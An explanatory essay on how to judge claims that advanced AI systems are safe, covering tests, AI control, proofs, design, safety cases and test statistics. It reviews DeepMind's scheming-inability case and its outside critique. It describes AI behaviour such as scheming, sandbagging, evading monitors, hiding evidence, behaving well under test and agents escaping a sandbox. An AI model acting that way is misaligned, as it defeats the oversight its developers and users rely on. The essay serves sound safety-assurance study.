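# Testing, control, proof and safe design: how to judge a claim that an advanced AI system is safe

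## Four grounds for calling an AI system safe

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Before anyone uses such a model, someone has to judge that it is safe enough. That may be a committee or board at the developer, a regulator, or a customer who wants the model to work on their files. The reasons they give are of four main kinds: tests found no unacceptable behaviour; safeguards would keep the harm small even if the model had bad aims; a mathematical proof shows that the system meets a written specification; or the builders designed the system so that the danger never arises.

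OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI evaluates both the model and the safeguards around it at each stage, from closed research to staff use to public release, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

### The basic terms

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It may be a fixed, scored set of questions, or it may be *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke failures and change their approach as they learn how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, also counts assessments after release as evaluations.

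A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do when it can. A locksmith can open most front doors but rarely opens one uninvited. Testers have to measure the two separately. To measure capability, such as whether a model can find security holes in software, they give it the task and push it as hard as they can. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for tests of propensity, which check whether the model did the right thing given a particular input. In one of its examples, a user who means no harm asks about the appropriate dose of a drug, and a bad answer could cause harm.

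*Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a propensity rather than a capability, so a misaligned model may be too weak to do damage, and a very capable model may behave well. A safety claim is hard to judge when a capable model has a *hidden objective*, a misaligned aim that it does not show in tests.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Many other industries have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system has to meet, the argument that it meets it, the evidence for the argument, and the scope, meaning the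 conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument establishes otherwise. Good test results are therefore not a safety case until someone explains why they are enough.

Critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think well of them. The practice is new in AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal it is working towards and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

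The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a safety claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reviewer multiplies the odds that the claim is true by this ratio to get the updated odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a model has no hidden objective, and the model then passes a test that 99 per cent of models without one would pass. If only 10 per cent of models with a hidden objective would also pass, the ratio is 0.99/0.10, or 9.9, and the odds rise to about 40 to 1. If 90 per cent of them would pass, perhaps because such models behave well whenever they suspect a test, the ratio is 1.1 and the odds rise only to 4.4 to 1. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence only if models with a hidden objective would usually fail it.

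### A coding agent and its limit

A hypothetical company uses a coding agent, an AI model with tools that let it read files, change code and run commands, for 1 million software tasks a year. The company will tolerate at most one serious unauthorised action in ten years, such as copying customer records to an outside server or switching off a security check to finish a job. The agent does 10 million tasks in that time, so the limit is one such action per 10 million tasks.

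The limit is an average rate, so any particular decade could exceed it. If the agent ran at exactly this rate and its failures were independent, about 37 per cent of decades would have no serious action and about 26 per cent would have two or more.

The units of a risk limit also matter. In a specimen safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability of one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The coding agent's limit is also one in ten million, but per task, which allows an average of 0.1 serious actions over a year. That is a million times more permissive, which seems reasonable when the worst likely outcome is a data leak.

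### The four grounds

Most safety claims so far have rested on tests. The simplest is the *inability argument*, in which the developer shows that a model lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, published around the beginning of 2025, describes how this reasoning drove a surge of new evaluations over the previous two years. If a model could not score well on a biology quiz, it was very unlikely to help anyone build a bioweapon. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted in the same article that inability arguments would fail within the next year. They already fail for the coding agent, which can do damage because it can edit the company's code and run commands. The company therefore needs to claim something about the agent's propensity, namely that it could do serious harm but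 doesn't do so often enough to matter.

That claim assumes that the agent behaves in real use as it did under test. To support it, the company needs results from many tasks that resemble the real ones, including some that offer a temptation, such as a password in a file the agent has no need to open. It also needs some reason to think that the agent did not change its behaviour because it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

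*AI control* does not assume that the model will behave well. Its proponents claim that serious harm would be rare even if the model were misaligned and working against them. Shlegeris, whose organisation develops tests for this approach, compares it to security in a bank. Some tellers are likely to be dishonest, so the bank makes it hard for them to steal. The company with the coding agent could have a second model read every change before it takes effect, and could keep customer records out of the agent's reach.

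The evidence for control comes from tests in which a red team plays the part of the misaligned model and devises attacks on the safeguards. Testers then check whether the model could carry out those attacks. So control does assume that the model isn't capable enough to get past the safeguards. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described the new claim to Transformer as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". Close monitoring may not be enough, and neither may sandboxing, which means closing a model off in a restricted computing environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

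Proof is the most ambitious ground. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that seek a quantitative safety guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These include research programmes that Christian Szegedy, Jeannette Wing, Stuart Russell and others had set out from 2020 onwards. Part of the case for these approaches is an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues think highly capable AI will need a comparable step beyond trial and error.

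A proof needs no assumption about the model's aims, but it depends on an accurate mathematical description of the company's computers and a specification that captures what the company means by a serious unauthorised action. The rule "The agent never writes to a file outside its own folder" is fairly easy to state formally, but "The agent never does anything that the company would seriously object to" is harder, and a proof of the first leaves out much of what the second would cover. The reviewer therefore needs a proof that an outsider can check and good reasons to trust the description and the specification.

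The last ground, *safety by design*, is ordinary in engineering. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Engineers also run tests, such as firing birds at an engine, but an aircraft isn't considered safe merely because it didn't crash in a test. For AI, design can mean changing the training so that a model never acquires knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons. It can also mean building a different kind of system, such as Scientist AI, a predictor proposed by the research organisation LawZero. Its developers would train it to explain data and never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

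A claim that an AI system is safe by design assumes that the developers know where the danger comes from, and that it doesn't return during training or through the software around the model. Records of how the developer built and trained the system are the natural evidence, but they are not enough on their own. The energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to show safety by following set design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach because it did not push developers to assess the safety of their systems thoroughly, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. Someone who claims that an AI system is safe by design should therefore also explain to the reviewer why the design choices prevent the harm.

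| Ground | Assumption about the model | Claim about the coding agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | It behaves in use as it did under test | It takes serious unauthorised actions no more often than the limit allows | Results on realistic tasks, and reasons to think they carry over to real use |
| AI control | It may be misaligned, but it cannot beat the safeguards | Even if it attempts such actions, they get through no more often than the limit allows | Determined attacks on the safeguards by a red team |
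| Proof | None about its aims | It meets the specification, or breaches it with at most a stated probability | A proof that others can check, and reasons to trust the world model and specification |
| Design | It lacks a particular source of danger | That danger does not arise | Records of design and training, an argument that links them to the harm, and checks on the finished system |

Evaluations apply to more than the first row. A red team that attacks the safeguards is running an evaluation, and so is a developer who checks whether a model trained without material on weapons lacks that knowledge. Someone who doubts that tests can settle whether a model is safe may therefore still want many of them.

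### What developers rely on now

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, still rely mainly on evaluations. Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that safety evaluations inform whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on. It also said that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from the same month, describes in-house testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well, both before and after release. Bengio and colleagues say more cautiously that release decisions "partially rely" on evaluations.

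The more elaborate safety arguments now mix these grounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to an inability argument. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this partly with an assessment of the models' alignment, partly with its experience of earlier models, and partly with an argument about its training processes, which is close to the design ground. A further claim resembles a control argument. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks it "somewhat likely" that its effects would stop short of catastrophe. That is noticeably weaker than "very unlikely", so the overall argument depends heavily on the claim that the misalignment is absent. None of the eight claims is a formal guarantee.

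Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that sell the models, though outside evaluators are gaining more access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it is doing this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with deep access can read that material and report their conclusions.

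A customer is in a worse position than METR. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into an argument about their own controls. It also found that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. The company with the coding agent can read what the developer publishes, but it has to write its own argument about its million tasks a year.

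## Writing a safety claim that can be checked

The coding company's argument starts with the wording of its claim. Nobody could say what would prove "The agent is safe" wrong. Safety requirements for self-driving cars can be much more exact. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car must not cross a lane boundary if another road user, travelling at a legal speed, would then have to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Anyone with a test track and an accelerometer can check whether the car meets this requirement.

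Getting into the lane is part of the car's job, while not forcing other drivers into a sudden manoeuvre is a matter of safety. Khlaaf thinks AI developers confuse the two when they treat a system as safe because it does what people intended. A system can do this and still cause harm. For example, an engineer might tell the coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent might do so by deleting the only copy of another team's records.

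### What the claim has to specify

Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. The risk depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, so a claim about risk needs both a severity threshold and a tolerated probability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a "catastrophe" as large-scale devastation of a stated severity, such as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. It holds an AI system responsible only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. The coding company needs a similar rule about causes. If a thief copies customer records with a stolen password while the agent happens to be working on the same server, the company shouldn't count the theft against the agent.

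A probability of catastrophe means little without a stated period or number of uses. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability over a *deployment window*, the time for which the system operates under the claim. If the window is a month and the developer renews the claim every month at the same risk, the probability over a year is about 1.2 per cent. Clymer and colleagues also want lower limits on the probability of worse outcomes. The aviation industry does this with a grid of five levels of severity against five levels of likelihood.

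Next, someone has to decide what the system includes. Clymer and colleagues include the AI models, the ordinary software around them and the people involved, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. This choice changes what counts as a failure. If the system is only the model, an attempt by the coding agent to send customer records to an outside server is a failure even if a firewall stops it. If the system also includes the firewall, the attempt is a failure only if the records get out.

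To describe the setting, Khlaaf proposes that AI developers borrow the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars. This describes the conditions in which a system should work properly, which for a car could be as narrow as motorways in dry weather. General-purpose models had no such description, and Khlaaf argued that their risks were intractable to assess because they had so many possible applications. The coding company can describe its setting more easily than the developer can, because it knows which code its agent works on, who gives it tasks and what it can access.

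Claims also go out of date. Users find new ways around a model's restrictions, and some systems go on learning after release. Clymer and colleagues propose that auditors check continuously whether a safety case still holds, and withdraw certification if it doesn't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may change without telling its customers. A claim may then describe a version that is no longer in use. A claim should therefore have an end date and list the events that would void it sooner.

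Feakins and colleagues object to building the safety case around a deployment window. In other safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case when they start development and maintain it until they retire the system, so it can influence the design. The objection is fair for a developer's case, since the developer chooses how to train the model. A customer gets the model after the developer has made those choices, and an end date at least forces the customer to review the case.

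### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases have three layers. Lee and colleagues describe a *claim* as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, *evidence* as material that establishes facts, such as test results, and an *argument* as the rule that connects them. Suppose the coding company claims that its agent does not send customer records to outside servers. The evidence is a network log from 10,000 test tasks, with no connections to unapproved servers. The argument is that the log supports the claim because it captures every connection, the tasks gave the agent customer records it could have sent, and the agent works in much the same way in real use. Any of these reasons could be false, so each is a further claim that needs its own support.

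People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template that went straight from evidence to the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of the case a *defeater*. For example, the coding company's log might turn out to miss encrypted traffic. The log would still be accurate about the connections it recorded, but it would no longer support the claim.

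A fixed rule is easier to check than an argument. Some aviation rules, for example, require a navigation system to place an aircraft within 10 nautical miles of its true position with a stated reliability. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn safety arguments into rules of this kind where they can. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases exist to allow flexible arguments suited to each system, and that fixed rules defeat this purpose. Both positions have merit, since an inspector can check the 10-mile rule quickly, but justifying the 10-mile limit still requires an argument.

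### Four types of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into four types. They illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Type | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe | What happens as AI becomes more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | The argument fails once the system can do the harmful task |
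| Control | The system could not cause the harm with the safeguards in place | The robber is in jail | The argument fails once the system can get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal | The argument can still hold, but it becomes harder to support |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge that the system is safe | The head of the security service says so | The argument can still hold if the advisers are honest and competent |

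To make an inability argument, a red team lists ways the system, or someone using it, could cause the harm. It then devises *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes that the system could complete if it were able to carry out those plans. To test whether a system could break into the developer's servers, for example, the team might give it information about a login system and ask it to find the weaknesses. If the system fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations, the developer infers that it couldn't carry out the harmful plans either.

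Clymer and colleagues think this can be strong evidence and that developers could produce it without a research breakthrough. But they rate it weak on scalability, meaning how far it applies to very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could probably also do some dangerous tasks, such as copying itself across the internet and earning enough money to keep running. In March 2024 they still thought evaluations strongly suggested that AI systems could not escape to an unmonitored server, but a little over two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

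A control argument works the same way, except that the red team tests whether the system can beat the safeguards. It therefore lasts longer than an inability argument but can fail for the same reason. Monitoring is still one of the three arguments that Clymer and colleagues rate highest on practicality, strength and scalability taken together, though none gets full marks on every criterion.

Trustworthiness arguments can hold even for a highly capable system, but good evidence for them is hard to find. The inputs that trigger bad behaviour may be too rare for testers to come across, and a capable system with a hidden objective might behave well until it saw a good opportunity to do otherwise. Clymer and colleagues expect that ruling this out in advanced systems will take fundamental research advances. Deferring to AI advisers doesn't avoid the problem, because someone first has to show that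 the advisers are trustworthy. If AI systems become able to defeat any safeguard, the case for safety will therefore depend entirely on showing that AI systems are trustworthy.

These types don't match the four grounds for safety one to one. Tests of capability support an inability argument, and tests of propensity support a trustworthiness argument. Clymer and colleagues also list formal certification, which is related to the proof approach, among the ways to support trustworthiness.

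### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for the company's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They considered how a model working inside the company might sabotage its code, research or decisions. In April 2026 Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, an external team, published a detailed review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

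One of the two branches of DeepMind's argument concerns the abilities that scheming requires. DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. *Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

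DeepMind set the threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. It reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited earlier work on how a misaligned model might deceive the people training it. A model could hardly do that on purpose without some idea that it was in training.

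The other branch concerns Gemini itself. DeepMind claimed that the model lacked either top human-level stealth or sufficient situational awareness. If severe harm requires both, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule out that harm. The logic is valid, so the case depends on whether scheming requires both abilities and whether Gemini lacks one of them.

DeepMind used five tests of stealth. In one, the model had to find a chance for subversion, act on it and hide the evidence. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The other three covered strategic rule-breaking over a long task, patterns of oversight, and sabotage of people's decisions.

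There were also eleven tests of situational awareness, in which the model mainly worked as an agent on a Linux computer with access to its own configuration. In nine of them, the model could not finish its task unless it inferred that it had to change a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs.

In DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. DeepMind compared the model's stealth with that of people, but warned readers to take the human results "with a pinch of salt". It also described its pass thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

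### What the outside reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. The company clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review does not record what DeepMind said about the draft.

Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for making a clear main claim that avoided the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned. They found the evaluations thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them publicly. They also considered DeepMind more explicit than most developers about how its argument worked and what might defeat it.

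The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own conclusion. Clymer and colleagues recommend something similar: that outside experts write a "risk case", in effect putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. In this instance, at least, the adversarial approach found many problems.

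DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind researchers had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left society to set the exact threshold. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society agrees on one, the developer has to state what scale of harm its case covers. For their review, they used losses of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They report that New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion of property damage. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed the Act's threshold but might not exceed the reviewers' threshold.

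The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A bad change to Android could affect billions of people. Nor could they tell whether the "model" included tools, memory and safeguards. They drew up their own description of the system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model itself. This matters a great deal for situational awareness, because a model that fails to discover something about its surroundings in a test may find it in its instructions or stored memory when deployed.

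DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors within four months, but it set no measurable conditions for when the case would lapse. Those four months, counted from publication, ended in September 2025. The case relied on the model lacking the ability to understand its surroundings and plan well. Meanwhile, DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve both abilities, since they make an agent more useful. Citing the case in support of a newer model would therefore require repeating the tests.

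Barrett and colleagues also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system made a bad change without needing exceptional stealth, and the ordinary controls did not stop it.

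Knight Capital's $460 million loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which weakens that example. Both events were also accidents that people noticed quickly, whereas DeepMind was mainly worried about covert sabotage. But the CrowdStrike example still refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because a misaligned model with access to a similar update system could cause the same damage on purpose and not care who noticed afterwards. DeepMind could repair the argument by limiting it to harm that requires lasting concealment, but it would then have to give up its broader claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording intentionally, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

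That assumption makes this look more like a control argument than an inability argument. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, an inability argument has to hold even if the system runs on a server that nobody monitors, whereas DeepMind's holds only if the oversight works. The reviewers noticed this confusion early on but did not pursue it. It matters because a control argument needs evidence about the safeguards, but DeepMind assumed that its oversight was effective. Its decision-sabotage test gave some reason for doubt, since models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without detection.

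Barrett and colleagues weighed the test results using the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio, but they gave their conclusions in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

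Part of the reason is that nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of one idea, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it was bad at using tools or gave up too soon. Among the stealth tests, the reviewers thought only those on covering tracks and evading a monitor meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They thought those on oversight patterns and decision sabotage counted slightly against it.

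DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have underperformed on purpose but did nothing to rule this out. Such a model could fail both the stealth and the awareness tests. Testing for both abilities would then give no extra protection, even though the safety case only requires the model to lack one of them.

DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests alone were enough to support such a serious claim, so even perfect tests would have left its case incomplete. In other safety-critical industries, engineers combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasoning behind the design and independent assessment. Barrett and colleagues go further and argue that tests which examine only a model's inputs and outputs can't provide enough assurance by themselves, partly for statistical reasons. One can reject that view and still think that DeepMind should have explained why behavioural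 tests alone were sufficient.

In DeepMind's defence, it had already raised 10 of the 20 objections that the reviewers listed as defeaters. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The model card, a short public document about Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper but reasonable for anything a company relies on to release a model. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

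### The coding agent's claim

The hypothetical company can now replace "the agent is safe" with something like this:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, serious unauthorised actions by the coding agent will take effect at an average rate of no more than one per 10 million tasks. The claim covers up to 500,000 tasks on the company's own code, done by one named version of the model with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards listed in the annex. An action is unauthorised if neither the task nor the company's written rules allow it, whatever caused the agent to take it. It is serious if it exposes customer records outside the company, switches off a security check in live software, or destroys data that the company cannot restore within a day. The claim lapses if anyone changes the model, tools, permissions or safeguards, if the agent starts a new kind of work, or if one serious unauthorised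 action takes effect.

The rate comes from the company's original tolerance of one serious action in ten years. Ten years would take 20 successive six-month claims, so at exactly that rate the company would expect 0.05 serious actions during each one. The chance of at least one in any six months would be about 5 per cent. A single serious action would not disprove the claim, but it would be surprising enough to justify stopping the agent and looking again. Six months without a serious action would not prove the claim.

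The words "take effect" place the safeguards inside the boundary, so an attempt they block does not count against the limit. The company should still record blocked attempts, because a sudden increase could mean the model has changed or someone has found a way to manipulate it. The words "whatever caused the agent to take it" mean that the claim covers honest mistakes, misaligned aims and instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file, so the company can count a failure without first working out the agent's motives.

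The claim does not cover harm from actions that the company authorised. The agent that deleted another team's records to free up disk space would not have breached the claim if the task and the rules allowed the deletion. The company can write a separate claim for such cases, or change its rules to forbid the agent from deleting anything without a backup.

The company can't enforce every condition alone. It controls the agent's tools and permissions, but the developer controls the model and could update it without warning. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the named version available until 30 June, or at least to give notice before changing it.

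## How much risk tests can rule out

Suppose the coding agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Suppose also that the company picks its tests at random from the tasks the agent will really do, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that a checker catches every serious unauthorised action. No real test programme is this good, so these conditions show the most that a clean test record could establish.

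### The 3/n bound

Let p be the probability that the agent takes a serious unauthorised action on any one task. The probability that it completes n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the company runs n tests and sees no failure, a large p is unlikely, because it would rarely produce that result. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p they would not reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. This largest p is therefore about 3/n, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate.

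After 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 10,000. That still allows 100 serious actions in a year of a million tasks, but the company tolerates only one every ten years. To show that the agent meets this limit, the company needs about 30 million clean tests, as many tasks as the agent would do in thirty years.

| Tasks without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Serious actions a year at that rate |
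|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 500,000 (six months of use) | 1 in 167,000 | 6 |
| 10 million (ten years of use) | 1 in 3.3 million | 0.3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

An agent with 30,000 clean tests may be far better than the bound suggests, but the tests can't show it. A good agent may also fail some tests. One that exactly met the limit would average three serious actions in 30 million tests, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding them all. Allowing for some failures requires more tests. A formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) implies about 77 million for an agent whose true failure rate is half the limit.

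### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced this arithmetic when computers took over flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical systems on civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

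*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, calculates how long it would take to test whether a system meets a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, testers could expect the first failure after 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

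Butler and Finelli then examined shortcuts, such as extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers repair it after each failure. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

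Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns because the ones that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, increasing total testing time nearly twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

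Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote on their outputs. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard input, so it is more likely to make the others fail too.

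Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. After 30,000 clean tests, the coding company would therefore face even odds of a serious action in the next 30,000 tasks, or about eleven days. To be much more confident than that, an observer must have had good reasons for confidence before the tests began.

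A good track record provides only limited amounts of this prior confidence. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, provided it closely resembles the earlier ones. That condition weakens Anthropic's appeal to its experience with earlier models, since each new model is meant to be more capable.

Very reliable software may still be possible. American telephone switches reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that developers who achieved such reliability could not know it until the product had been used a great deal. They suggested designing the wider system so that its safety doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines already told engineers never to assume that safety-critical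 software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at its most demanding safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic and shows that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

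Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. The coding agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because the company can run thousands of copies at once on stored tasks. Money is then a bigger obstacle than time. If each test cost a hypothetical $1, 30 million tests would cost $30 million.

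In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and noted that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so more now depended on whether the simulator and the checker were trustworthy. Nobody can read 30 million agent records, so the company has to rely on an automated checker. If that checker misses half of all serious actions, the bound doubles, and the company needs 60 million clean tests to restore the original bound.

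### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those in the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of the agent's real tasks, or 10,000 a year, involve customer records, but only 30 of the 30,000 tests do. Only those 30 tests count towards the bound for that kind of task, so the bound is 3/30, or about 10 per cent, which allows roughly 1,000 serious actions a year from those tasks alone.

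*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting the results by how often each class is expected to occur in use. This corrects for testing some classes too much and others too little, provided every important class has enough tests.

The company can also use the imbalance to reduce the number of tests it needs. If serious actions were possible only in the 1 per cent of tasks that involve customer records, 300,000 clean tests of those tasks would support the same claim as 30 million clean tests across all tasks. The company would first have to make sure that the agent couldn't do serious damage during the other 99 per cent, for instance by limiting its permissions.

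Weighting doesn't help when the test changes how a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format did not predict the size of the gap. Testing a model without the tools and software around it can therefore misrepresent how safe it is as an agent. The scores don't measure how often models take serious unauthorised actions, so the company can't simply add 5 points to its own failure rate. But someone who claims a rate of 1 in 10 million needs a good reason to think no such gap exists. The gap could be even larger if the model can tell it is being tested.

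### Failing a test and lacking an ability

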